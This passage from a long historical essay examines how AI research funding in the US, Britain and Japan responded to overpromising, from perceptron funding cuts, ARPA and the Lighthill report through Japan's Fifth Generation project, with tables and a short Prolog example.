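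An extra layer fixes this. One unit can detect that at least one input is 1, and another that both are. A final unit computes exclusive-or by subtracting the "both" signal from the "at least one" signal. Researchers already knew in 1969 that the proof did not apply to networks with more layers, but they had no way to train them. Nobody could work out how much each weight in the middle of a network had contributed to a wrong answer. Backpropagation, which solved this problem, was not widely used until the 1980s.

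After the book was published, neural-network funding "soon dwindled to almost nothing", according to a standard AI textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. Large grants stayed hard to find until the early 1980s. This was a funding collapse for neural-network research, though other AI research continued.

The 1958 publicity is a weak explanation for the loss of perceptron funding. It set no deadline for the perceptron to become conscious, so sponsors could not point to a missed one. Minsky and Papert's book gave them a clearer reason to leave by proving that the existing device could not do some very simple things. The proof did not cover deeper networks, but that would have been a difficult defence for a grant applicant who had no way to train one. However, the evidence that the book affected funding comes mainly from later histories rather than from anything the Navy is known to have said at the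 time.

Sponsors also had an attractive alternative in symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates symbols according to explicit rules of logic. It had produced the theorem-proving program that Simon described in 1957. Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon, who founded the laboratories that ARPA backed, all preferred it. Shannon wrote in 1963 that he did not expect spectacular results from simulated nerve nets within a decade or two. Minsky and Papert's book probably put an end to the nerve-net approach, which was already losing to symbolic AI.

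### ARPA's grants after the Mansfield Amendment

ARPA reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than all other funders combined, and Haigh writes that most of the money went to MIT and Stanford. The grants seldom specified deliverables, so researchers made their promises in proposals and speeches instead.

Congress then restricted the agency to projects with a direct military purpose. Most accounts date the change to the Mansfield Amendment of 1969, while Haigh dates it to 1973. The rule affected much more than AI, and responsibility for basic research moved towards the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency.

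AI laboratories now had to show that their work would soon produce something the military could use. The American Study Group report, a Defense Department study of the field, was very negative about its near-term prospects, as was the Lighthill report in Britain. DARPA, as the agency was by then called, moved its money towards projects with definite goals, such as autonomous tanks and battle management systems. By 1974, open-ended AI grants were hard to get.

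The best evidence that missed promises mattered comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who described colleagues promising more each time they fell short. He told the writer Daniel Crevier that people at DARPA wanted some researchers "taught a lesson" by having their $2-million-a-year contracts cut to almost nothing. Moravec was not a DARPA official and was speaking years later, but his account is specific and describes anger at particular people, which a general change in the law would not explain.

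Other evidence suggests that the law caused the funding cuts. Simon's deadline for a computer to become chess champion passed in 1967, and ARPA kept funding AI. Licklider had never counted on human-level machines by 1970. Congress would have worried about military research during the Vietnam War even if AI researchers had made more modest predictions.

The law and the gap between what AI laboratories had promised and what they had produced probably worked together. The law triggered the cuts, but a laboratory with a useful military system could have met the new requirement whatever its founder had predicted in 1957. The AI laboratories had been free for a decade to follow their own interests because of what their machines were expected to do eventually, so they had little to offer an official who wanted something for the Army soon.

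### Speech Understanding Research

ARPA's Speech Understanding Research programme, which began in 1971, had the precise targets that its general grants lacked. A group under Newell drew them up, at a time when almost nobody had built a system for connected speech, meaning ordinary sentences without a pause after each word. Three teams demonstrated systems five years later. One was at Carnegie Mellon University, one at the contractor Bolt, Beranek and Newman, and one was a partnership between the System Development Corporation and the Stanford Research Institute. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy came closest to the targets:

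| | Target | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | Many | Five |
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Task | One restricted task with its own grammar | Document retrieval with a restricted grammar |
| Errors of meaning | Under 10% | About 5% |
| Computing per second of speech | About 300 million instructions | About 28 million instructions |

Harpy, like the programs of 1957, succeeded on a problem that its designers had simplified. They compiled every sentence that the grammar allowed into one large network of speech sounds. The program compared a recording with paths through this network and, at each moment, dropped all but the most promising ones. Restricting the search to allowed sentences kept the combinatorial explosion under control, but a user who phrased a sensible request in some other way would not get a sensible response.

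In the usual account, DARPA officials had hoped for a system that could obey a pilot's spoken commands, and believed that researchers had promised one. They were disappointed to get a program that understood words only in particular orders. In 1974, feeling duped, they cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year. The whole programme cannot have ended then, since Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Harpy two years later. The story may confuse a cut to one contract with the programme's planned finish in 1976.

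If the usual account is even roughly right, this case fits poorly with the idea that missed promises end funding. Carnegie Mellon met nearly all of the written targets, and the money still stopped. The promise that failed was about pilots and was not among those targets. Van Lente's point that promises turn into requirements applies here, except that the sponsor and the researchers seem to have understood the requirements differently. The funding may also simply have run its course, since ARPA had set up a five-year programme and it ended after five years, when the agency was under pressure to show military results. Companies later built successful speech recognition products on techniques from the Carnegie Mellon work.

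### Was there a first AI winter?

Haigh uses headcounts to argue that there was no AI winter in the 1970s. Membership of SIGART, the AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American computing society, roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, to 1,241, and then nearly tripled, to about 3,500, by mid-1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, when one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART. Almost 1,000 people registered for the field's international conference in 1977. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in Google's collection of digitised books throughout the 1970s. Its growth stalled only in the mid-1960s, which most histories call a golden age.

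These figures rule out a general loss of interest, but they are weak evidence about funding, because joining SIGART was cheap and a researcher could do it even as a grant ran out. Haigh allows that people at the "highly visible sites" may have suffered. ARPA had concentrated its spending on a few laboratories, so a cut there could remove a large share of the field's funding while affecting only a small share of its researchers.

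Memories of the elite laboratories are also mixed. Danny Hillis, later a well-known computer designer, visited MIT's AI laboratory in 1974, the year the winter supposedly began, and remembered it as in a state of "explosive growth". When he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the problems "were looking more difficult". Nilsson's view that total funding held up is hard to check, because Muehlhauser did not compile funding figures and Haigh counted members. The evidence that a few famous laboratories lost open-ended money is much stronger than the evidence that funding collapsed across the field.

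Researchers became more careful about dates. The forecasts Muehlhauser examined include only three individual predictions of human-level machines made between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec.

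## The Lighthill report and British AI funding

In the early 1970s the Science Research Council (SRC) was the main funder of university science in Britain, and the University of Edinburgh had the country's most important AI laboratory. In 1972 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a survey of AI for the council in which he dismissed much of what the laboratory's founder, Donald Michie, was trying to do. British AI was then poorly funded for about ten years. This is usually attributed to the council losing patience with failed predictions, but the council was also dealing with a bitter quarrel at Edinburgh and requests for expensive American computers.

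### The quarrel at Edinburgh

Michie had worked with the codebreakers at Bletchley Park during the Second World War and came to believe that people could build machines that think and learn. In 1963, while he was Reader in Surgical Science at Edinburgh, he started a small research group in a flat. Three years later it became the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception. According to *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024), the money came from a large SRC grant that Michie held with two scientists from Cambridge, the psychologist Richard Gregory and Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical chemist who had become interested in how the brain stores information.

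Michie wanted to find design principles for intelligent robots, while Gregory and Longuet-Higgins wanted to use computer models to understand the mind. According to Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, the three disagreed from the start. Gregory handled much of the department's routine administration until he left for Bristol in 1970. Jim Howe took over his research group and later ran the department. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) describes growing friction after Gregory left over who should do the administrative work and who could use the computers. The university split the department into several smaller ones under a steering committee, but this didn't help.

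Edinburgh and Sussex, the other main centre, were also pressing for money to buy American hardware. They wanted the PDP-10, the computer that most American AI researchers used, because it would run the programs those researchers had already written.

Accounts differ on which of these troubles moved the council to act. Howe writes that the SRC invited Lighthill because it had heard about the discord. Bushell puts more weight on the worry that British AI wasn't delivering the results it had promised, and on the cost of the computers. The introduction to Lighthill's survey more blandly cites the growing number of applications the council was getting in a field that crossed several disciplines.

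Lighthill held Isaac Newton's old chair at Cambridge and was an authority on fluid flow. He knew little about AI, and the council's chairman, Brian Flowers, wanted an outsider. Lighthill's papers show that he worked on the survey for 39 days and charged £12.60 a day (Agar, *What is science for?*, 2020). He finished in July 1972. The SRC published the survey the next year with comments from four other scientists, in a volume now known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). The published version omits everything Lighthill had written about particular British projects and contains no costed recommendations.

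### Three kinds of AI

Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, sorted the field by what each kind of work was for:

- **Advanced automation (category A)** aimed to replace people at particular jobs, such as reading printed characters, assembling products or working out the structure of a chemical.
- **Computer-based study of the central nervous system (category C)** used programs to test theories about the brain and behaviour.
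- **Building robots (category B)** was supposed to be a bridge between the other two. A "robot" here was anything that imitated a human skill without doing a useful job, so the category included chess programs and programs that answered questions in English.

Lighthill thought automation and brain studies had both disappointed people, but he approved of them because each had a clear purpose and outsiders who could judge the results. Automation faced tough competition from ordinary engineering. A British firm had used conventional methods to build an automatic landing system for large aircraft, and had convinced regulators that it would fail less than once in ten million times. The AI program he praised most in this category was DENDRAL, which inferred chemical structures from laboratory measurements. It worked because its designers had built a great deal of detailed chemistry into it. Brain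 studies had given psychologists a way to weed out theories that could not be made to work.

Robot building had no such outsiders. Researchers justified it by what it would contribute to the other two categories, but Lighthill thought it had contributed too little. He considered a general-purpose problem-solving program "as remote as ever". He also wondered whether men built robots to make up for being unable to give birth, which annoyed the men who built them.

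The best evidence against Lighthill's view was a program by Terry Winograd at MIT that could converse about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. Lighthill called it a remarkable piece of work but warned that one success did not establish a trend. The program needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming to converse slowly about a table-top, and he expected its methods to fail on any bigger subject.

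Lighthill expected that over the next 25 years automation would merge into engineering, and brain studies into psychology and biology. He predicted that robot building would lose prestige and then funding. Because he was writing for the body that supplied much of that funding, his prediction could help cause the loss.

Agar found it ironic that Lighthill's three categories resembled Michie's own. In the 1960s Michie had written a report on British computing for the council that drew the field as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, the study of the brain at the other, and a "bridge" with a question mark on it between them. The resemblance is so close that Agar thinks Lighthill must have taken his categories, directly or indirectly, from Michie.

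### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill blamed the field's disappointments mainly on the combinatorial explosion, the runaway growth of a search as it looks more steps ahead.

The table shows how many positions a program faces at the last step of a search if it has 10 choices at each step. Search speeds in 1973 depended on the machine and the problem, so the times assume a round 1,000 positions a second. The last two columns show the same search if the program can reject eight of the ten choices at each step.

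| Steps ahead | Positions, 10 choices | Time | Positions, 2 choices | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 100 seconds | 32 | 0.03 seconds |
| 10 | 10 billion | 116 days | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 20 | 100 billion billion | 3.2 billion years | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes |

A computer could examine 36 million positions in ten hours. With 10 choices at each step, that is enough to finish a seven-step search but not an eight-step one. A machine a thousand times faster would get only three steps further in the same time.

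Rejecting bad choices early helps much more. Researchers call a rule of thumb for doing this a heuristic. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who wrote one of the four comments, gave the example of looking for a letter from the SRC in the file marked "SRC". The letter may be somewhere else, but the rule usually saves a search of the whole office.

Lighthill accepted that heuristics worked but objected that people had to supply them. A chess program played at the level of a good English county club player because its programmers had built in their knowledge of which positions were good, and the machine contributed only speed and reliability. A chemistry program needed different knowledge, which people also had to supply. He concluded that AI would succeed one narrow subject at a time, with no general method that carried over between them.

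Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that it did not matter that people had supplied such knowledge, because the research question was how to express it and use it in a program. He thought nobody could yet say how far heuristics would go on large problems, and called Lighthill's pessimism on this point "almost an act of faith". McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* adds that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, although some had briefly been too optimistic about general heuristics for proving theorems.

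Lighthill was right about the programs of 1972. His survey also reports a consensus that nobody in the twentieth century would build a general system able to learn and handle a large store of knowledge, and that prediction was also correct. The general methods that eventually worked learn their own rules of thumb from data, which Sutherland had identified as an unsolved problem.

### The replies and the debate

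Sutherland wrote the longest defence of robot building. He said the B should stand for "basic" research, with its own aim of discovering what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour. He also thought the wilder forecasts did not affect the value of what researchers had achieved. But he was scathing about British work and put most of it about seven years behind the three main American laboratories. Because Britain had so few first-class people, he advised against spending a large sum, such as £1 million, straight away. He wanted the council to send young researchers to America, buy a PDP-10 and give generous support for five to seven years to anyone in Britain who showed real promise.

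Needham largely agreed with Lighthill. He pointed out that several ideas AI researchers claimed as their own had come from elsewhere in computing, including machine translation, which he called a technological failure but not an intellectual one. He thought "artificial intelligence" was a "rather pernicious label" for a mix of activities, and that the council would be wrong either to stop funding them all or to give them special access to money.

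Longuet-Higgins also sided mostly with Lighthill, against his own colleague. He valued AI for what it could reveal about human thought, and proposed the name "cognitive science" for that work. He objected only that Lighthill's survey focused too much on the brain's hardware and too little on its software. He did have some sympathy for Sutherland's idea of basic research.

Michie complained that Lighthill had read the leading Americans without asking for their views, and implied that Lighthill had visited Edinburgh without asking to see its robots. He compared a robot to a wind tunnel, since both are equipment for testing theories. He argued that nobody would call "building wind tunnels" the bridge between aircraft design and the study of bird flight, because that bridge is aerodynamics. The comparison was well suited to Lighthill, who had once run the Royal Aircraft Establishment. Michie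 then used much of his response to argue for a PDP-10 computer.

McCarthy thought Lighthill's three categories left out the field's main work, the study of how to represent information and solve problems, whether the solver is a person or a machine. "Lighthill had his shot at AI and missed," he wrote. But he conceded that inventors of supposedly general methods had published mistaken predictions with time scales, and he asked them to be more guarded. He could not see how to set a date by which AI had to play master-level chess or count as a disappointment.

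In 1973 the BBC filmed Lighthill debating Michie, McCarthy and Gregory at the Royal Institution in London. McCarthy (1990) recalled arguing that slow progress was no reason to abandon a science, since people had studied turbulence, part of Lighthill's own field, for 100 years without fully understanding it. Lighthill replied that it was time to give up on turbulence too, which left McCarthy "completely floored". McCarthy regretted that the BBC cut the exchange, because he thought it would have shown viewers how readily Lighthill gave up on a science. This account rests on McCarthy's memory 17 years later, and he misdated the debate by a year, but it fits Lighthill's impatience with unapplied work throughout the survey.

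American researchers also wrote to Flowers. Agar lists a May 1973 letter from Nils Nilsson and ten others at four American institutions, and a June letter from Charles Rosen of the Stanford Research Institute.

### Who lost money

In the usual account, the British government stopped supporting AI at most universities. Bushell writes that funding for basic AI research "dried up quickly", and Howe describes a massive loss of confidence that lasted a decade. Neither gives a sum for what any group lost. What happened to the people at Edinburgh is clearer:

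| Group | After the report |
|---|---|
| Michie's robotics | The university moved Michie to a separate research unit in 1974. Work on Freddy II, a robot that assembled toys from a heap of parts, lasted until about 1976. |
| Bernard Meltzer's automated reasoning | Meltzer became head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence in 1974, and the work continued. |
| Howe's work on children's learning | It continued in the new department. |
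| Longuet-Higgins | He moved to Sussex in 1974 and kept his Royal Society professorship until 1988. |
| Gregory | He had been in Bristol since 1970, with money from the Medical Research Council. |

Williams and colleagues call these years "a lean time" for the new department and count four academic staff by 1979. The department had shrunk partly because two of its leading theorists moved to Edinburgh's computer science department that year. The staff grew to 15 only after 1983, when the government's Alvey Programme brought new funding.

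Researchers continued to do good work with little money. David Warren and colleagues wrote an influential version of the programming language Prolog for the DECsystem-10, the later name for the PDP-10, so at least some Edinburgh researchers seem to have got access to the machine they had asked for. Alonso notes in a history of the British society for AI researchers that it became an independent body in 1974.

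The cuts seem to have fallen hardest on Michie's programme and on people who might have entered the field. Gregory and Longuet-Higgins had other sponsors. Automated reasoning survived, although Lighthill had listed theorem proving as a disappointment.

### Reason or justification

Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, argues that the SRC commissioned the report specifically to justify taking money away from Michie's laboratory. Agar, whose research Haigh cites, claims only that the council gave a "preliminary steer" to a report that looked independent. Flowers could have let Lighthill know what he expected to hear without having decided on a cut. The council also gave Michie and Sutherland space to attack the result, which would have been odd if it wanted only a pretext.

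Lighthill probably didn't need much steering, because his views on research made him unlikely to admire a program that moved simulated blocks. Agar shows that he believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. He once held back a paper on aircraft noise for sixteen months so that he could rewrite it for engine designers.

In a November 1982 letter to John Kingman, by then the council's chairman, Lighthill claimed that the changes after his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, "while Michie moved to the sidelines". Lighthill had an obvious interest in presenting the outcome as a success, but he measured that success partly by what had happened to Michie, a difficult professor.

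Lighthill wrote that "in no part of the field" had discoveries produced the major impact that researchers had promised, but broken promises do not explain which work he favoured. He wanted the council to support automation, even though it included machine translation, which he called the most notorious disappointment of all, and the recognition of ordinary speech, on which he thought large sums had been "wholly wasted". He thought robot building had disappointed people more, but it also had no practical users or scientists in an established field to vouch for it.

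Lighthill also did not point to a deadline that had passed. The boldest predictions he quoted came from letters scientists had sent him, and they concerned the 1980s and the year 2000. He used them to show that researchers were still making wild claims, which he thought made it fair to judge the field against its earlier ones. In the same year, a panel of computing specialists reviewed machine intelligence for the SRC and recommended special encouragement for it, so the field's record was evidently not bad enough to settle the matter by itself.

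The failed predictions still mattered because they made it easy for Lighthill, an outsider with two months for the task, to make his case. Even McCarthy admitted that some of them had been foolish. But they look more like the justification for the cut than the reason for it, since the council was already worried about a divided department and a large computer bill. Flowers might never have written to Lighthill if the three founders had got on, or if Michie had been content with a British computer.

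## Japan's Fifth Generation project

In October 1981, while British AI was still short of money, the Japanese government invited computer scientists from several countries to Tokyo to discuss a ten-year plan for a new kind of computer. The planners called it the fifth generation because it would follow four generations of machines, built from vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very dense chips. They intended it to converse in ordinary language, translate documents and reason from large stores of knowledge. By 1992 the project had produced fast parallel computers, but none that could hold a conversation. The government funded the project for the full ten years and then for three more, though many people remember it as one of the great failures of the 1980s AI boom.

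### What the planners announced

The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which ran Japan's industrial policy, sponsored the project. In 1979 it asked the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit, to study what computers the country would need in the 1990s. In its summary of the findings, JIPDEC (1982) described systems whose intelligence would "approach that of a human being". People would communicate with them by speaking, writing or drawing, and the systems would interpret even vague requests. JIPDEC also expected social benefits, including higher productivity in farming and public services, lower energy use and better care for an ageing population.

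The planners divided the work into 27 projects and gave most of them numerical targets. The computer scientist Brian Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, went through them one by one. These are some of the main ones:

| System | Interim target | Final target |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | None stated | 100,000-word vocabulary and 90% accuracy, at no more than 30% of the cost of human translation |
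| Answering questions | 2,000 words and 1,000 rules | 5,000 words and 10,000 rules |
| Typewriter that takes dictation | A few hundred words | 10,000 words |
| Picture store | 10,000 items | 100,000 items, each retrieved within 0.1 seconds |
| Playing Go | Amateur subgrade 10 | Amateur grade 1 |
| Database machine | 100 gigabytes | 1,000 gigabytes |
| Inference machine | None stated | 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences a second |

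In 1984, Gaines thought the project's targets for translation, question answering and speech were not very demanding. He pointed out that expert systems already used up to about 2,500 rules, and that speech researchers had already met the American target of 1,000 words. But he worried that people were overselling the project as a whole, as they had oversold AI in the 1960s, and asked whether another backlash would follow.

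### The narrower engineering plan

In 1982 MITI and the computer companies set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to carry out the project. Its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, borrowed about 40 engineers, all under 35, from the companies for three years each.

ICOT's main deliverable was the inference machine in the last row of the table. Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's planners, described it in an article that Kahaner, an American official in Tokyo, later summarised for colleagues. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) gives the goal as a prototype with 1,000 processors. The engineers had three years to develop the basic technology, four to build subsystems and three to put them together.

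The planners had presented the programme from the top down, starting with what users would want. Gaines noticed that ICOT was working from the bottom up, starting with the parallel machines that new chips had made possible. He thought it best to regard translation and the other applications as test cases for pushing the hardware to its limits.

John McCarthy, the AI pioneer who had debated Lighthill, visited ICOT, asked who was working on common sense, his own specialty, and was told "no-one". In a magazine article, *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1984), he called building the parallel machines a straightforward engineering task that would almost certainly succeed. He was much more doubtful about intelligent processing of knowledge, because it needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule, and he didn't think engineers on a three-year loan were likely to make them.

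Some of the stated goals were so vague that the project could not fail to meet them. The IPSJ Computer Museum, run by Japan's main computing society, gives the project's technical goal as research on "new computer technology oriented toward knowledge-based information processing". A few working prototypes would satisfy that. But an official could check whether the project had reached its target of 100 million inferences a second.

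MITI also knew that the project was risky. Its representative at the Tokyo conference, a Mr Okamatsu, said that the government should pay for research that was too slow and risky for companies. He called the project a complete departure from Japan's earlier practice of developing computer technology only after other countries had announced it. A visitor from the US National Bureau of Standards told the organisers to expect significant failures as well as successes, and IBM's Schorr agreed that some things would fail.

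### Logic as a language for machines

An ordinary program lists instructions for the computer to carry out. In logic programming, the programmer writes facts and rules and then asks a question, and the computer searches for a proof of the answer. Prolog, the best-known language of this kind, came out of work in the early 1970s by Alain Colmerauer in Marseilles and Robert Kowalski, then in Edinburgh.

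ICOT's researchers hoped to use logic throughout computing. A 1986 paper from the project, *Research and development*, suggests that logic could become a "unifying principle" for computer hardware, programming, databases and AI. Ueda (2018), in *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency*, calls this the project's "central working hypothesis". Logic also had a commercial attraction, because most work on Prolog was going on outside the United States. According to *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009), MITI hoped that Japanese companies could use Prolog to leapfrog the Americans and shed their reputation for copying.

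A small Prolog program about trains might contain three facts and a rule:

```
train(tokyo, nagoya).
train(tokyo, sendai).
train(sendai, aomori).
reach(X, Y) :- train(X, Z), train(Z, Y).
```

The facts list direct trains. The rule means that a traveller can reach Y from X with one change if there is a train from X to some station Z and another from Z to Y. Suppose someone asks whether `reach(tokyo, aomori)` is true:

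1. Prolog matches the question to the rule, setting X to Tokyo and Y to Aomori. It now has two goals to prove, `train(tokyo, Z)` and `train(Z, aomori)`.
2. It looks through the facts in order. The first one fits the first goal and sets Z to Nagoya.
3. The second goal is now `train(nagoya, aomori)`, and no fact matches it.
4. Prolog goes back, erases Nagoya and tries the next fact, which sets Z to Sendai.
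5. The second goal is now `train(sendai, aomori)`, which matches the third fact, so the answer is yes.

Programmers call step 4 backtracking. Prolog searches and handles dead ends automatically, so the program contains no instructions for either.

A logical inference is roughly one successful match between a goal and a fact or rule. This example takes four, in steps 1, 2, 4 and 5. Engineers measured their machines in logical inferences per second, or LIPS. The home-computer magazine COMPUTE! (1983) estimated that an Apple II could manage about 100 LIPS and the big computers of the day no more than 100,000. At that rate, an Apple II would need about a twenty-fifth of a second to answer the question about Aomori.

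LIPS measure how many small reasoning steps a machine takes per second, including useless ones. Going from 100,000 LIPS to ICOT's top target of 1 billion is a 10,000-fold increase. Because of the combinatorial explosion, a search with ten choices at each step would look only four steps further ahead in the same time.

### Why ICOT gave up automatic search

Logic programs seemed well suited to parallel computers because one processor could check trains from Nagoya while another checked trains from Sendai. Gaines explains that it is harder to work on both halves of the rule at once, because both must use the same station. Backtracking makes this worse. If a processor has already sent other processors the value Nagoya for Z, and they have started work with it, the system has to find them all and undo that work.

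Prolog also had no good way to describe processes running side by side and exchanging messages, which an operating system for a parallel computer has to manage. Furukawa called this a serious problem inherent in the language. ICOT's researchers studied newer logic languages by Keith Clark and Steve Gregory, and by Ehud Shapiro, before Kazunori Ueda designed a simpler one called Guarded Horn Clauses. It became the core of KL1, the language of ICOT's parallel machines.

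In these languages, each rule starts with a test called a guard. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) explains that the computer executes only the first rule whose guard succeeds, a method known as committed choice. If a programmer rewrote the train example in this style, with no test to tell the two trains out of Tokyo apart, the computer might commit to Nagoya, find no train from there to Aomori, and answer no, because it couldn't go back and try Sendai. To get the right answer, the programmer would have to write the search by hand, for example by listing every station with a direct train from Tokyo and checking each one.

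ICOT therefore gave up part of what had made logic attractive for AI to make its hardware practical. Programmers could still build search on top of KL1, and ICOT produced a parallel theorem prover. Furukawa called KL1 the most important achievement for the project's success, because one group could build machines to run it while another wrote software in it. *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* is more critical, and describes ICOT's difficulties with a standard exercise in parallel programming, in which many programs may read a shared record at once but a program needs exclusive access to change it.

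### How the promise grew abroad

Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, a leading developer of expert systems, lectured at the Tokyo conference. In 1983 he and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation: Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Computer Challenge to the World*. According to McCarthy, the book's two main messages were that knowledge engineering, the craft of building expert systems, would dominate computing by the 1990s, and that America was in deep trouble unless it organised a comparable effort.

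Feigenbaum had a lot of success with this argument. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh's article in Communications of the ACM, describes Feigenbaum's warning that Japan could overtake America in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. Feigenbaum wanted a national plan, which he compared to a space shuttle programme for knowledge systems. Tohru Moto-oka, the conference chairman, had ended the Tokyo meeting by calling Japan's project the space shuttle of the knowledge world. Feigenbaum co-founded three companies in the field, so he stood to gain if Americans took the threat seriously.

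The book presented a risky experiment by a few dozen young engineers as a race between national industries. McCarthy complained of "apocalyptic language" suggesting that only one country's computer industry could survive, and pointed out that ICOT was a tiny part of Japan's computer effort. Journalists made the ICOT project sound bigger, and according to Gaines, much of the press confused it with a separate MITI project to build a conventional supercomputer, which did target an established American market.

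Britain's government reacted before the book came out. It sent a delegation to the 1981 conference and considered joining the Japanese project, but decided it would do better to copy the approach at home. A committee under John Alvey, a technology director at British Telecom, proposed a national programme in 1982. The Alvey Programme ran from 1984 to 1990 and covered microchips, software engineering, human-computer interfaces, and AI, under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems". Ray (1993), in a study for a Japanese government institute, uses the programme as an example of Europe's response to the Fifth Generation.

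The American military began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, and the European Community started its own programme, ESPRIT, in 1984. ESPRIT eventually cost about $5.6 billion, more than thirteen times as much as the Japanese project, though only part of the money went to AI.

These governments treated Japan's spending as evidence, much as the membrane filtration engineers had when they asked what Japan was funding. None of the governments had seen a working fifth-generation computer, because ICOT's first machine, a single-user workstation, started running only in December 1983. The new programmes also changed how governments paid for research. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, the British computer scientist Philip Treleaven considers this the project's main effect outside Japan. He recalls that European companies and universities had previously had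 very little contact, even within the same country.

### What ICOT had built by 1992

ICOT built its first machine for the project's programmers to use. Its designers, Nishikawa, Yokota and colleagues, estimated its speed at 20,000 to 30,000 logical inferences per second, and it ran at about 30,000. By June 1992, when ICOT presented its final results at another conference in Tokyo, it had several parallel inference machines and an operating system for them. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* describes the machines as the world's most powerful for processing symbols, with about 1,000 processors in total.

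Furukawa's figures allow an estimate of how close the 1992 machines came to the target. He expected a single circuit board to eventually reach about 20 million LIPS, 100 times the speed of a board in those machines. Each processor took up one board, which implies about 200,000 LIPS per processor. A thousand processors together could reach 200 million LIPS, near the bottom of the target range, but only if no processor ever had to wait for another. The processors were also spread over several machines. ICOT reported that practical programs ran "several dozens to hundreds of times" faster than on one processor. A hundredfold improvement would be about 20 million LIPS.

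The project roughly met its speed target on paper, but real programs usually ran slower. Furukawa expected that by about 2000 a machine the size of a large cabinet could reach 1 billion logical inferences per second.

Results for the other goals were much weaker:

| Goal | Result by 1992 |
|---|---|
| Reasoning from large knowledge bases | Two database systems, Quixote and Kappa-P, which ICOT tested on biological data |
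| Conversation and answering questions | A research program called DUALS for understanding language, but nothing a member of the public could talk to |
| Translation | No system among the achievements in ICOT's overview |
| Dictation | No system among the achievements in ICOT's overview |
| Go at amateur grade 1 | Missed, and no program anywhere played that well until the 2000s |

ICOT had programs for legal reasoning, analysing genetic data, designing chips and proving theorems. But its 1992 overview lists natural language among the future applications of its technology, even though conversation in everyday language had been one of the main reasons for building the machine in 1981.

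The project cost 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). In Furukawa's breakdown, spending grew from about 8 billion yen in the first three years to 21 billion yen in 1989–1991. Even then, the project spent about 7 billion yen a year, while Japanese electronics and communications companies spent more than 2 trillion yen a year on research.

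The companies had little use for the machines. Ordinary mass-market processors were improving so quickly that special hardware for logic soon lost its advantage. ICOT gave its software away, but most of it ran properly only on ICOT's own computers, so ICOT spent much of the next two years adapting KL1 and its operating system to standard workstations.

### Failure or training ground?

MITI held a workshop in 1992 to collect opinions on the project. The *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* describes the foreign evaluators as researchers who had "cooperated and encouraged" the work, so they were unlikely to be harsh. This makes the doubts of one evaluator, H. Gallaire, more telling. In *Report on FGCS Project*, he writes that he never believed ICOT could succeed with very significant parts of the "grand plan". He had at least expected to see people using some of the technology by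 the end, and was disappointed to find few real applications and no direct effect on computer manufacturers.

Treleaven judges the project much more kindly on similar facts. He admits that some of the estimates for speech were too ambitious, and that it was easy to call the decision to rely only on logic a mistake. But he argues that ICOT had no alternative in 1982, because neural networks were "a good seven years away", and he calls the project a major success for its effect on Japanese software research. His argument is fair to the engineers, but it also implies that the planners promised translation and dictation without a method that could deliver them.

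The claim that the project trained people is easier to support. According to Alain Michard, who reviewed the 1992 conference, ICOT grew from about 40 researchers to about 200, including foreign visitors. The companies' engineers returned to their employers after a few years, so more people worked there over the course of the project than at any one time. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* credits the project with developing a generation of researchers in fields that Japan had neglected, and with speeding up work on parallel logic languages elsewhere. The training was a real benefit, but training 200 engineers would presumably have cost a ministry less than 54 billion yen.

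Some defenders go further and deny that the project was ever meant to succeed commercially. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that improving Japan's industrial competitiveness "was never the goal" and that the government was paying for basic research to benefit the international community. Odagiri and colleagues (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, also treat the project as basic research, and use it to examine whether a consortium of government and industry is a good way to organise such work.

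The 1982 documents only partly support that defence. Okamatsu did tell the Tokyo conference that the government would limit itself to basic research, and that Japan wanted to make an international contribution. However, JIPDEC also wrote in its summary that the project would help the computer industry develop more creative technology and give the country "bargaining power", and that knowledge-based industries would help Japan meet international competition. Competitiveness was one goal among several, and MITI's defenders dropped it after the companies failed to benefit.

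### What happened to the funding

The project's clearest funding setback came at the start, before ICOT could have missed any goals. Okamatsu told the 1981 conference that MITI wanted about 10 billion yen for the first three years and was constantly arguing about it with the Ministry of Finance, which was trying to cut government spending. The project got about 8 billion.

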